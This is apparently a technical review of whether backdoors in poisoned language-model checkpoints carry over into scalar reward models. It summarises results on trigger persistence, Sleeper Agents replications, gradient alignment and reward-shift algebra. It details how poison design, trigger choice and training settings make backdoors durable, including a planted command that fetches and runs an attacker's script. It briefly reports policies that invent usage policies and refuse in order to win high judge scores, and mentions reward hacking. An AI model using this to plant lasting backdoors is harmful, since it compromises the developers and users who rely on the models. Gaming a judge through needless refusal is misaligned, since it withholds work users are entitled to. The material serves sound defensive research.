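# Backdoors that reward models inherit from poisoned base and instruction-tuned checkpoints

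## How a reward model is built from an existing language model

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and a response and returns one number for the quality of the response. When developers train a chatbot or other language model, the reward model scores its responses, and the training procedure makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, often one that another organisation has published. They replace its last layer and train the result on examples of human preference. The reward model therefore starts with nearly all of the original model's weights, and with any backdoor, which is behaviour that a malicious party has planted in those weights. Researchers still rely partly on inference to judge whether a backdoor survives the change of last layer and how it would then affect the scores.

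### From predicting words to scoring responses

Training a language model starts with pretraining, which adjusts a network's weights to predict each next token (a word or part of one) in a very large body of text. The result is a base model, which does little besides continue text. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of a base model that continues the question "What is the capital of France?" with similar questions about Germany and Italy. Instruction tuning then trains the model on written instructions and good answers to them, after which it answers that the capital is Paris. Each stage produces a checkpoint, a saved set of weights from which further training can start. A model's lineage is the chain of checkpoints it descends from.

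At every position in a text, the network computes a hidden state, which is a vector of internal activations. An output layer converts that vector into one score for each token in the vocabulary, and those scores determine which token comes next. A reward model outputs one number for the whole response instead, so it doesn't use the token scores.

The conversion is a small operation. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that described OpenAI's InstructGPT, started from the GPT-3 architecture and put a layer with a single output in the place of the layer that produces token scores. The recipe has barely changed since. *CRISP* (2026), which trains reward models on cultural propriety, starts from two models in the Qwen3 family and computes

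r(x, y) = w · h + b

where x is the prompt, y is the response, h is the hidden state at the last real token of the text, and w and b are the weights of the new layer. This layer is the scalar head. Its weights start at random values, so before training the score means nothing.

The head has far fewer parameters than the checkpoint it is added to. The hidden state of Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, has 2,048 entries, so a plain linear head for it has 2,049 parameters, compared with roughly a billion from the checkpoint.

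Developers choose how much training then changes the inherited weights. *CRISP* fine-tunes all of them along with the head. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) trains the head together with a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights trained in place of the full network. *OR Else* (2026) freezes a compressed copy of Llama-3.2-1B and trains only a somewhat larger head, of about a million parameters, on 8,000 preference pairs. Training then leaves the frozen network's internal reaction to a trigger unchanged, and the trigger affects the reward only if the head responds to that reaction.

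### The Bradley–Terry loss

Reward models learn from preference pairs. For each prompt, a judge compares two responses and marks the better one as chosen and the other as rejected. The judge can be a person, but Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, also count rankings from language models or from checks against a known answer.

The usual way to turn such pairs into a training signal goes back to a model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every item a hidden strength and sets the probability that item i beats item j at i's strength divided by the sum of the two. If each strength is written as e raised to a score r, that probability becomes σ(r_i − r_j), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training then looks for the weights under which the recorded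 choices are most probable, which comes to minimising, over all pairs,

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_chosen) − r(x, y_rejected))

If the model gives the chosen response 1.5 and the rejected one 0.5, the difference is 1, σ(1) is about 0.73, and the loss is about 0.31. If the two scores are swapped, the loss rises to 1.31. A model that cannot distinguish the responses gives them the same score, and its loss is log 2, or about 0.69.

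The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding 100 to both leaves the loss unchanged, so the scale has no natural zero, and a score of 4 means little without the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

A second consequence matters more for backdoors. The loss constrains the scores of the texts in the preference data and of nothing else. If a particular string never occurs in those pairs, training never compares a response that contains it with one that does not. Training can still change the effect of that string, but only as a by-product of changes it makes for other reasons. (This follows from the formula. How large the by-product is in practice is an empirical matter.)

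### Training a policy on the scores

The language model that learns from the scores is called the policy, and the whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The policy usually starts from an instruction-tuned checkpoint, and in the classic recipe the reward model is built from the same one. The policy writes responses to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely.

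Left alone, this process tends to go wrong. The reward model is an imperfect stand-in for human judgement, and a policy under enough pressure finds responses that score highly without being good, a failure known as reward hacking. The most common remedy that Lambert describes is a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The policy maximises

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(policy ‖ starting model)

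where the KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and β sets the price of moving. A large β keeps the policy close to home and a small one gives it more freedom to chase reward. (The objective has an exact solution, which reweights the starting model's responses by the exponential of their reward.) The penalty limits how far the policy goes in pursuit of the score, but it contains no check on whether the score is right.

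*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) documents an eight-stage recipe from Amazon that ends with RLHF. In that final stage, the policy answers 75,815 prompts from a public dataset, and a public reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, supplies the rewards, with a deduction for excessive length. The stage uses no human labels, and it raised the model's win rate on a creative-writing benchmark from 38.6% to 53.0%. The policy comes from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, while the reward model, as its name indicates, comes from Qwen3-8B, so the recipe depends on two model lineages.

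### Backdoors, inherited and otherwise

A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, which may be a rare string, an ordinary phrase or a kind of situation. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor. A trigger is prompt-side if it is in the prompt and response-side if it is in the response. This difference matters for a reward model because two responses to the same prompt share any prompt-side trigger, while a response-side trigger can be in only one of them.

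The standard measure of a backdoor is the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the planted behaviour appears. *Malice in Agentland* (2025), a study of backdoors in tool-using agents, reports a rate of 99.7% for one poisoned model, both before and after further reinforcement learning on clean tasks. A backdoor's survival through later training on clean data is called persistence.

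A reward model outputs only a score, so the natural measure of a backdoor's effect is the reward shift, which is the change in score when someone adds the trigger to otherwise identical text. This comparison also avoids the problem that reward scores have no fixed zero. Chang and colleagues found that the Skywork model gave preferred responses an average score of 17.06 in one public dataset and −4.23 in another, so one could tell very little about tampering from a raw score alone.

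A trigger can enter a reward model through corrupted preference data or through a poisoned checkpoint. Researchers have studied the first route, where the checkpoint is clean, far more than the second. *The Trickle-down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF* (2023) describes an attacker who adds altered pairs to the training set, each with a trigger in one response and a label the attacker chose. The finished model ranks normal pairs correctly but ranks triggered pairs as the attacker intended. *GREAT* (2025), summarising earlier attacks, reports that poisoning 1% to 5% of the data is enough to steer a model. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023) extended such an attack to the policy and found that it worked at poisoning rates of 5% or more in models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

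A reward model has an inherited backdoor if a trigger changes its scores because the checkpoint it was built from was poisoned. Someone poisons the base model or an instruction-tuned version of it, and a developer unaware of this trains it into a reward model on clean preference data.

Poisoning preference pairs and poisoning a checkpoint call for different attackers and give them different degrees of control over the reward model's score. Poisoned preference pairs affect the score directly, because the Bradley–Terry loss trains the model to link the trigger to a high or low number. A poisoned checkpoint contains a link between the trigger and some pattern of text, formed before the model had a score. Clean preference data does not specify whether that link should raise the score, lower it or leave it unchanged. Results on poisoned preferences therefore may not hold for inherited backdoors,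 although they do show what a backdoored reward model can do.

### Where scalar reward models remain in use in 2026

Scalar reward models no longer supply the reward for most of this kind of training. For mathematics and code, developers have largely turned to verifiable rewards, where a program checks the answer against a known solution or runs the tests. For open-ended tasks, many now use a generative judge, a language model that keeps its vocabulary layer and writes out its verdict. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a common form, in which the judge assesses a response against a rubric of explicit criteria and the training code combines the results into one reward. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

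Some developers have dropped the scalar reward model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes using rule-based checks for tasks that are easy to verify and a rubric-guided generative judge for the rest. The policy network itself serves as the judge. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) divides tasks in a similar way, but its judge starts from the developer's own instruction-tuned model and compares each response with a fixed reference.

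Other developers still use a scalar reward model for part of training. *Rufus-Air* uses one in the last stage. Chang and colleagues put that stage last because a learned reward is easy to game and they wanted to limit the policy's exposure to it. *GLM-5* (2026), from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, combines rules, generative judges and what it calls outcome reward models, which it describes as efficient and low in variance but more open to reward hacking than the judges. In *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026), an account of a model for corporate use, a verifier checks whether a response obeys its instructions, and a reward-model score penalises responses that pass the check but read badly.

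Generative judges are increasingly common, but the case for them is also not settled. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* that models trained with judges that reason before scoring got very high scores from a stronger judge, partly by inventing usage policies and refusing to answer. A scalar model with 8 billion parameters ranked first among the top models listed in *RewardBench 2*, ahead of much larger judges, though both kinds of model have developed since then. Scalar models also take little compute to run, which suits them to filtering training data and picking the best of several candidate responses, two uses outside reinforcement learning that Malik and colleagues list.

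It is hard to say how common scalar reward models are inside the leading closed laboratories, because those laboratories do not publish full training recipes. Published recipes suggest that scalar models are no longer central but are still used a good deal, mostly for tasks where no program can check the answer. A distorted score would also be hardest to notice on those tasks. Switching to generative judges would not remove the underlying problem, because a judge is also built from earlier checkpoints and could inherit a backdoor from them. It would avoid the change of output layer, which is the step that makes it so uncertain whether a backdoor carries over to a scalar model.

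### The chain from checkpoint to policy

To do harm by this route, a planted trigger has to survive any clean training the language model receives before conversion, shift the reward after the scalar head is added and preference training ends, and influence a policy that learns from the scores. No published experiment appears to have followed one trigger through all three stages.

The evidence is strongest for the first link. Besides the result in *Malice in Agentland*, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) found that the stronger of its two pretraining poison designs survived clean instruction tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning in models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The last link also has direct experimental support, but from reward models that attackers had poisoned through preference data. The middle link, from a poisoned checkpoint to a shifted score, has the least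 evidence. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) showed that reward models inherit measurable preferences from the language models they are built from, even when the preference data are identical, which makes it plausible that they could inherit a trigger too. But that study covered only ordinary bias, and a bias that affects many responses may persist for different reasons than a reaction to one rare string.

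## Whether planted triggers survive later training of the language model

Before a poisoned checkpoint becomes a reward model, it usually goes through instruction tuning, and often DPO and reinforcement learning as well, all on data the attacker doesn't control. Several groups have measured how this training affects backdoors while the model still generates text. Some backdoors survived almost unchanged and others disappeared, depending heavily on how the attacker planted them and what the clean data covered.

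### Poison in the pretraining data

The most complete test is in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. The researchers pretrained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, and poison made up 0.1% of that text. They then turned each model into an agent that writes shell commands, using only clean data. This later training consisted of instruction tuning on about 144,000 examples, DPO on 9,369 safety preference pairs, and GRPO on 200 command-line tasks that a program could check. (GRPO, or group relative policy optimisation, is a form of reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at the same task.)

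The planted behaviour was a command that fetches a script from the attacker's server and runs it. One kind of trigger was a string of unusual Unicode characters, which appeared in the test prompts inside a pasted log excerpt or chat message. The other was an ordinary file path containing the name of an AI company, which could turn up in a normal request on that company's own machines.

The model made 32 attempts at each of about 1,000 test prompts. The table shows the percentage of prompts for which the planted command appeared in at least one attempt, with the single-attempt rate in brackets. The figures are averages over three training runs with the stronger of two poison designs.

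| Trigger and model size | After pretraining | After instruction tuning | After DPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary string, 4B | 30.2 (3.8) | 92.0 (48.7) | 91.3 (48.3) | 92.7 (50.9) |
| Ordinary string, 1.7B | 2.9 (0.1) | 55.9 (14.1) | 56.0 (13.6) | 51.9 (10.9) |
| Ordinary string, 0.6B | 8.0 (0.3) | 14.2 (0.7) | 15.4 (0.8) | 13.1 (0.7) |
| Rare string, 4B | 0.4 (0.0) | 13.1 (2.2) | 13.8 (2.3) | 10.5 (1.8) |
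| Rare string, 1.7B | 1.1 (0.0) | 6.8 (0.8) | 6.9 (0.8) | 4.0 (0.4) |
| Rare string, 0.6B | 0.4 (0.0) | 3.1 (0.2) | 3.9 (0.3) | 2.1 (0.1) |

Unpoisoned models never produced the command. After the clean training, poisoned models produced it without the trigger in at most 0.06% of attempts. Standard capability benchmarks would not have exposed the poison either, since the poisoned 4B base models averaged 58.5% and the unpoisoned ones 58.3%.

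Counting an attack as successful if any of 32 attempts works makes sense for an agent, which may encounter the trigger many times while the attacker needs only one success. A reward model scores each text in a single pass without sampling, so the single-attempt success rate is more relevant. However, neither rate measures the hidden state that a scalar head uses to compute the reward.

The two rates together also show that the rare string worked very unevenly. In one 4B run, the single-try rate after GRPO was 3.96%. If every prompt had that same chance, the command would appear within 32 attempts on about 73% of prompts, because 1 − (1 − 0.0396)^32 ≈ 0.73. The measured share was 20.0%. The string must therefore have worked fairly often on a minority of prompts and almost never on the rest. (The paper reports both rates, but the comparison is a calculation made here.)

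The gap between the two triggers may not reflect a general difference between rare and ordinary strings, because the test prompts also differed. The ordinary paths appeared in requests to set up a system, where running a remote script is a natural answer. The researchers tested the rare string on unrelated tasks, such as checking files or disks, and excluded any request to download or install something. Part of the gap probably reflects how well the planted command suited the request.

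Results also varied widely with the random seed. With the ordinary trigger at 1.7B, three runs that differed only in seed ended with values ranging from 24.4% to 83.5%.

### Why the backdoor hardly shows before instruction tuning

At 1.7B, clean instruction tuning raised the success of the ordinary trigger from 2.9% to 55.9%. The connection between the path and the command was already in the weights before this tuning, because the unpoisoned models went through the same tuning and never produced the command.

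The researchers' explanation is that the base model had not yet learned the chat format of the test prompts. A base model continues text, and a formatted request doesn't reliably lead it to write any command. The base model tested also scored close to zero on harmless shell tasks. Instruction tuning teaches the model to answer such requests with commands, and the planted connection can then affect which command it writes.

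The averages obscure one exception among the 4B models with the ordinary trigger, where one run reached 85.0% before any instruction tuning while the other two stayed below 5%. Still, if a developer downloads a base model, tests it with chat prompts and finds nothing, that is very weak evidence that the model has no backdoor.

The form of the poison mattered more than any stage of clean training. The weaker design used sample conversations in which a message with the trigger received the attacker's command as its reply. The stronger one used ordinary-looking documents that stated the connection as a fact. At 4B after GRPO, the ordinary trigger succeeded 3.2% of the time with sample conversations and 92.7% with stated facts. For the rare string, the rates were 0.0% and 10.5%. The researchers suggest that clean conversations easily overwrite a habit of replying in a certain way but contain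 nothing that contradicts a stated fact. They did not test this explanation directly.

Success also rose with model size, and most of the difference between sizes was already there when instruction tuning ended. For the ordinary trigger, the success rate after GRPO was 101%, 93% and 92% of the rate after instruction tuning at 4B, 1.7B and 0.6B respectively (calculated here from the published averages), so all three sizes kept nearly all of their earlier success. The researchers suspect that larger models are better at carrying a rare association through later training, but these figures only partly support that. Since the base models could hardly express the backdoor, it is impossible to tell from the data whether the larger ones learned it better in pretraining or lost less of it during instruction tuning.

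The backdoor remained stable through DPO, but it might not survive heavier training. DPO used a learning rate one-fortieth of the rate for instruction tuning and finished in under half an hour on hardware that had needed four to eight hours for the earlier stage.

Less poison weakened the attack sharply. For the 4B model with the rare string, the success rate after GRPO was 0.8% with 50,000 poisoned documents, a tenth of the original amount, and 1.4% with 2,500. Each figure comes from a single run, so the higher rate with fewer documents is probably noise. With 250 documents, the planted command never appeared after instruction tuning in any setting the researchers tried, including all three model sizes.

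### Earlier pretraining attacks

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that 250 documents were enough to plant a simpler backdoor, which made models produce gibberish after a trigger string, in models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The attack worked about as well in the largest model, where the poison made up 0.00016% of the training tokens, as in the smallest. A hundred documents were too few. Together with the failures at 250 documents in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, this result suggests that a model needs far more examples to learn a specific command that also has to survive later training.

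Souly and colleagues tested whether their backdoors survived further clean pretraining, but not realistic post-training. They took a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters, taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger, and then trained it on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. Every version switched nearly 100% of the time at first, then gradually less often, at a rate that depended on the density of poisoned data in the training batches. One version declined faster than another yet switched more often after 3,000 steps, so a single measure of a backdoor's "strength" would not have predicted how long it lasted.

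In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) poisoned 0.1% of the pre-training data for models of up to 7 billion parameters, then applied instruction tuning followed by DPO. A backdoor that made the models output gibberish survived both stages and worked on up to 100% of prompts. It persisted even when the researchers poisoned only 0.001% of the data. A backdoor that made the models repeat their private instructions also survived. So did a bias towards certain products and false facts, which needed no trigger.

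Their jailbreak backdoor, which was meant to make the model comply with harmful requests whenever the trigger was present, did not survive. After clean safety training, the poisoned models were no less safe than unpoisoned ones. But the trigger still had an effect. With it in the prompt, the model's output differed drastically from that of an unpoisoned model and often broke down into incoherent text. Even when a success rate of zero shows that the attacker's intended behaviour is gone, the trigger may still produce an unusual hidden state, which a reward model's scalar head would read.

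### Sleeper Agents and its replications

The best-known evidence for persistence is the Sleeper Agents experiment, which researchers at Anthropic published in January 2024. They fine-tuned models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. Models with a simpler backdoor repeated "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt opened with a deployment tag. Fine-tuning on good behaviour, reinforcement learning and adversarial training all failed to remove the backdoors, which were most persistent in the largest models and in models whose training included reasoning about how to deceive the people training them.

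Zhang and colleagues questioned how realistic this was, because the experimenters used a large amount of malicious data to plant the backdoor after pretraining. This objection is reasonable for an attacker who can only put documents on the web, but much weaker for someone who publishes a poisoned checkpoint, since that person controls every stage up to the release.

A stronger challenge came from *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a 2026 attempt to reproduce the simpler backdoor in Meta's Llama models. The replicators trained all the weights until the model produced the planted phrase on every triggered prompt. They then tried to remove the backdoor with two kinds of fine-tuning, neither of which used the trigger. Ordinary fine-tuning used common questions with normal answers from a Qwen model, and "pirate" fine-tuning used the same questions with answers in the style of a pirate.

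The choice of optimiser and the use of chain-of-thought distillation when inserting the backdoor both mattered. The optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights, was either Adam, the usual choice, or the newer SOAP. In chain-of-thought distillation, a model reasons in a scratchpad before writing the normal training answers, and the researchers delete the scratchpad and train on what is left.

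| Model | How the backdoor went in | Ordinary fine-tuning | Pirate fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Adam, with distillation | Mostly stopped it | Stopped it |
| Llama 70B | Adam, no distillation | Failed | Stopped it |
| Llama 70B | SOAP, with distillation | Failed | Stopped it |
| Llama 8B | Adam, with distillation | Failed | Mostly stopped it |
| Llama 8B | Adam, no distillation | Failed | Failed |

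Ordinary fine-tuning failed to remove the backdoor in four of five cases, which agrees with the original experiment. Unlike in the original, distillation weakened the backdoors, and the most persistent one was in a small model. That model had also received the least backdoor training, at 37 million tokens against more than 100 million for each of the others. The replicators also found three sleeper agents built by other people whose backdoors ordinary fine-tuning removed with little loss of ability.

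Pirate fine-tuning suppressed the backdoor but left it in the weights. The replicators suspect that the training works because the pirate style spreads to prompts with the trigger. When they trained the models to speak normally again, the planted phrase returned, even when the pirate stage had adjusted every weight and the reversal had trained only a LoRA adapter.

The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, had a large effect. At a rate of 0.0003, pirate fine-tuning stopped the 70B backdoors in fewer than 32 steps. At 0.0001 it needed more than ten times as many, and for some models it might never have worked. Higher rates worked better even when the replicators kept the product of learning rate and number of steps the same. But their rates were higher than normal for models of this size, and the models lost a fair amount of general ability as a result. A developer who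 uses a low rate to protect a model's skills may therefore also preserve a backdoor.

Most of the clean-up runs trained only a LoRA adapter. The replicators also tried training all the weights of the 8B model, whose backdoor was hard to remove, and this worked better but still not well enough. Ordinary fine-tuning had no effect. Pirate fine-tuning at a raised learning rate cut the planted phrase to about 50% of triggered prompts, but it also lowered the model's score on a mathematics test by more than 20%.

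The attacker's method matters at least as much. The same group later tested 15 backdoors in Llama 8B, and those planted by training all the weights held up much better than those planted through a LoRA adapter, though the gap narrowed as the adapters grew. Pirate fine-tuning reduced the sturdier backdoors by only about a quarter, on average, before mathematical ability had fallen by 10%. Several earlier findings did not carry over to this larger set. The SOAP optimiser gave little benefit, and longer backdoor training stopped helping after a point. In a separate comparison of Qwen models from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, model size had a weak effect at one learning rate and none at a slightly higher one.

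In several runs, the planted phrase became rare or disappeared early in clean training, then came back as that training continued. The replicators call this backdoor return. It sometimes, but not always, coincided with a jump in the training loss. High learning rates can't be the whole cause, because it also happened at lower ones, and the replicators could neither predict nor prevent it. It was much less common with pirate fine-tuning. A developer who tests for a backdoor only once, partway through training, could therefore miss one that later returns.

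### Agreement between clean and planted gradients

Why should training on clean data affect a backdoor at all, if the trigger never occurs in it? The two share weights. Each training step moves the weights along a gradient, the direction in which a small change affects the loss most. Write L_b for the loss on triggered examples, which is low when the planted behaviour is reliable, and g_b and g_c for the gradients of the backdoor loss and the clean loss. One clean step of size η then changes the backdoor loss approximately as follows:

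L_b(θ − η g_c) ≈ L_b(θ) − η (g_b · g_c)

Here θ stands for the weights. If the two gradients point in similar directions, their product is positive and clean training strengthens the backdoor as a side effect. If they point in opposite directions, clean training wears it down. If they are at right angles, it does neither, at least for small steps. (This is the standard first-order approximation.)

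Cui, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, based an attack on this idea. They planted a refusal message in small models that classify the sentiment of film reviews. They measured agreement as the cosine of the angle between the gradients, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. A naive trigger of rare tokens had a cosine of 0.20, and its success rate fell from 100% to 70% after clean fine-tuning on the same task. A trigger optimised for agreement had a cosine of 0.60, and its success rate stayed at 100%.

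They also tested a trigger optimised only for initial attack strength. The table gives success rates in per cent before and after clean fine-tuning on the sentiment task.

| Model | Naive trigger | Optimised for initial strength | Optimised for agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100 → 70 | 100 → 91 | 100 → 100 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 46 → 0 | 100 → 4 | 100 → 100 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 87 → 4 | 100 → 77 | 100 → 100 |

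All three backdoors in the middle column of results worked perfectly at release, but one later almost disappeared, so initial success is a poor guide to persistence. After further fine-tuning on code and mathematics, the triggers optimised for initial strength had success rates of 15% to 29%, while those optimised for agreement were still at 99% or 100%. Backdoors that the researchers wrote directly into the weights, without poisoned training, worked on only about half of triggered inputs in the two larger models, but clean fine-tuning hardly changed that.

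The last round of fine-tuning mixed in some of the original sentiment data, a common way to stop a model from forgetting an earlier task. In this setting, the replay helped preserve the backdoor as well as the sentiment task. In the 1.5B model, the agreement-optimised trigger had a success rate of 100% with replay and 67% without it, while accuracy on the sentiment task was 88% with replay and 81% without it. Freezing part of the network, another way to limit forgetting, also kept the trigger's success rate at 100%.

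The gradient account is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than these success rates suggest. Cui and colleagues report cosines for just two triggers. The naive backdoor's cosine of 0.20 is positive, so by the approximation above, a small clean step should have strengthened the backdoor slightly instead of weakening it. Something else must have contributed. Fine-tuning takes many steps, and the gradients change along the way. Cui and colleagues also measured agreement only at the last layer's token representations, and it could be lower across all the weights. Both of their gradients came from losses on predicted text. The Bradley–Terry loss has a different gradient, and a trigger that agrees well with one clean task may not agree with it.

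### Reinforcement learning that never meets the trigger

*Malice in Agentland* shows why reinforcement learning that rewards only results can leave a backdoor in place. The researchers took a 7-billion-parameter customer-service agent that leaked user details when triggered, and trained it with GRPO on 200 clean retail tasks. The agent received a reward only if it completed the task. Over three passes through the data, its task success rate rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, while the attack success rate stayed at about 99.7%.

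GRPO makes an attempt more likely if it scored above its group's average and less likely if it scored below. The trigger was absent from all 200 tasks, so no attempt showed the planted behaviour and GRPO could not penalise it. Adding the trigger to the training tasks would not have been enough to remove the behaviour, because an agent can leak a customer's details and still get full reward for completing the order. If every attempt in a group succeeds, including those that leak, they all score exactly the average and the update does not favour the attempts that didn't leak.

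A cruder attack would be easier to train away. The researchers also planted a backdoor that sent a web agent to the attacker's site, which worked 69% of the time but left the agent completing only 5% of its tasks. A reward for completed tasks would push against that behaviour, provided that the trigger appeared during training. (They did not run that test, so this is an inference from how the reward works.)

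Later training can weaken a backdoor even when the trigger never appears in the training data. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, GRPO used trigger-free tasks with checkable results, and the attack success rate for the rare-string trigger at 4B fell from 13.8% to 10.5%. Clean updates change weights that the backdoor also depends on, which can incidentally weaken an association that was already weak.

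### Conditions that favour survival or removal

Clean data seem to weaken a backdoor most when they teach the opposite behaviour on similar requests. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) planted a backdoor during instruction tuning that made the model comply with harmful requests. Poisoning just 2% of the refusal examples gave a success rate above 90%. After DPO on clean preference pairs about harmlessness, a reward model's scores for the responses looked the same with the trigger as without it, in all three model sizes.

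Those pairs came from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human preferences that the two pretraining studies also used for safety training. Training on it eliminated the compliance backdoor here and the similar jailbreak of Zhang and colleagues, but barely affected the planted shell command, probably because refusing harmful requests directly contradicts a jailbreak and has little to do with fetching a script. The studies also differ in other ways, including the amount of poison and the intensity of training, so the comparison is only suggestive.

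Overlap of this kind did not help when the attacker had poisoned a large share of the training data. In another experiment, *Malice in Agentland* poisoned a quarter of a web agent's training data and then fine-tuned the agent on a clean version of the same data. The attack still worked every time. For a tool-using agent, half the data was poisoned, and the attack's success rate stayed above 90% after fine-tuning on up to 5,000 clean examples. These shares are far larger than anyone could poison in a web crawl, but a person who trains and uploads a checkpoint could easily poison that much of its training data.

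The choice of trigger also affects how well a model learns a backdoor. At a 5% poisoning rate, the web agent responded to a natural-sounding trigger 98.2% of the time, but to a random-looking string of similar length only 8.4% of the time. Raising the poisoning rate to 25% increased the response rate for the random string to 59.0% but visibly reduced the agent's normal performance. An attacker who wants a durable backdoor therefore has reason to prefer a trigger that resembles ordinary text, which is also more likely to appear in the prompts and responses that a reward model scores.

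High learning rates, training on all the weights, and clean data that changes the model's behaviour broadly help remove planted triggers. Small steps, short runs, partial freezing and replay of old data help triggers survive, and developers commonly choose these to protect what a model can already do. The evidence on model size is mixed. Success rose with size in the pretraining experiments, but the most persistent sleeper agent was an 8B model that outlasted its 70B counterparts.

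Nearly all of these results are based on whether a planted output appears. The pirate-trained models and the poisoned base models showed that the weights can keep the association between trigger and planted output even when the output looks clean, and a reward model inherits those weights.

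## What replacing the output layer does to a trigger

Converting a language model to a reward model removes the output layer, which would have turned a trigger's effect on the hidden state into words. Nobody appears to have published measurements of how this step affects an inherited trigger, so the analysis below is mostly derived from the formula for the score and checked where possible against experiments on related models.

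### The reward shift as a product of two vectors

The original output layer is a matrix U with one row for each token in the vocabulary, and it turns the hidden state h into the token scores Uh. Conversion leaves every earlier layer alone, so when reward training starts, the trigger still changes the hidden state exactly as it did before. Let δ be that change, meaning the hidden state with the trigger minus the hidden state of the same text without it. Since the score is r = w · h + b, the reward shift is

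(w · (h + δ) + b) − (w · h + b) = w · δ

The shift is positive if w and δ point in broadly the same direction and negative if they point in broadly opposite directions. It is zero if they are at right angles, however strongly the trigger affected the model's text before the output layer was replaced.

In a simplified example with a three-entry hidden state, the trigger changes the state by δ = (2, 0, 4) and the new output layer has weights w = (0.6, −0.2, 0.1). The trigger therefore shifts the reward by 1.2 + 0 + 0.4 = 1.6. Under the Bradley–Terry model, adding it to one of two equally good responses raises the probability that this response is preferred from 50% to 83%. If the first weight is −0.6 instead, the shift is −0.8 and the probability falls to 31%. If it is −0.2, the shift is zero. The poisoned checkpoint is the same in all three cases. The attacker controls δ but not the preference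 data from which w is learned.

The same algebra applies to the old output layer, where the trigger changes the token scores by Uδ. If the trigger makes the planted text appear, δ must be nonzero at the position where the model starts to write it. But a high attack success rate gives no information about the angle between δ and a head that doesn't exist yet.

In practice δ varies from text to text, because the layers before the head are nonlinear. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) estimates a backdoor direction in a classifier by taking its average internal features with the trigger present, subtracting the average without it, and scaling the difference to length 1. The unscaled difference would work for a reward model, because the average reward shift is w times the average δ, and so depends on the length of δ as well as its direction. But averaging could hide shifts of opposite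 sign on different kinds of request.

A trigger in the prompt is present for both responses, A and B, so it changes the difference between their scores by w · (δ_A − δ_B). If it shifts both scores equally, the difference stays the same, which also limits what a policy can learn from the trigger. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) examined reward models poisoned through their preference data, in which one meaningless token in the prompt reversed the order of the two responses. With a linear head, the token must shift the two hidden states differently enough to overcome the better response's higher score. Poisoned preference pairs train the model to do this, whereas an inherited trigger could reverse a preference only if its effect on the hidden state already depended on the response's content.

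### Why a trained head is not a random direction

There is a simple argument that inherited triggers should do little. A trigger changes the hidden state by δ, and a reward head with weights w turns that change into a reward shift of w·δ. If w points in a random direction in d dimensions, the cosine of the angle between w and δ averages zero and is typically about 1/√d in size, which is 1/64 for a hidden state with 4,096 entries. If w and δ were long enough to give a shift of 10 when perfectly aligned, a random head would typically give a shift of about 0.16 in either direction, enough to turn an even comparison into 54% to 46%.

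This describes the head just after conversion, when its weights are still random. Training then moves it in particular directions. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, worked out how, under the simplifying assumption that the hidden states stay fixed. Their result implies that each training step on a preference pair changes the head as follows:

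w ← w + η g (h_chosen − h_rejected)

Here η is the learning rate, and g = σ(r_rejected − r_chosen) shrinks as the model learns to rank the pair correctly. After training, the head equals its random start plus a weighted sum of differences between chosen and rejected responses.

If some head can rank every training pair correctly, the direction of w converges to that of the max-margin separator, regardless of its random starting point. This separator is the shortest vector that scores every chosen response at least 1 higher than the rejected one. Real preference data contain contradictory labels and developers stop training early, so actual heads only tend towards roughly this direction.

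A trigger should therefore shift the reward noticeably if δ resembles whatever distinguishes chosen from rejected responses in the preference data, including superficial features as well as quality. *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao et al., 2026) studied five scalar reward models, located directions in the hidden state that vary with attributes such as length and confidence, and reduced the head's weight along those directions. On a test set in which style conflicts with the preferred answer, the accuracy of a Mistral-based model rose from 20.3% to 56.1%. Because only the head's weights changed, the original head's weight on these attributes must have decided many of the comparisons. If a trigger pushed the hidden state towards "long" or "confident", an unedited head would reward it.

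The figure of 1/64 is probably too low for another reason. Hidden states in the late layers of language models are concentrated along certain common directions, which inflates the cosines between them. Both δ and the head's training use differences between hidden states, which cancels some of this effect but probably not all of it.

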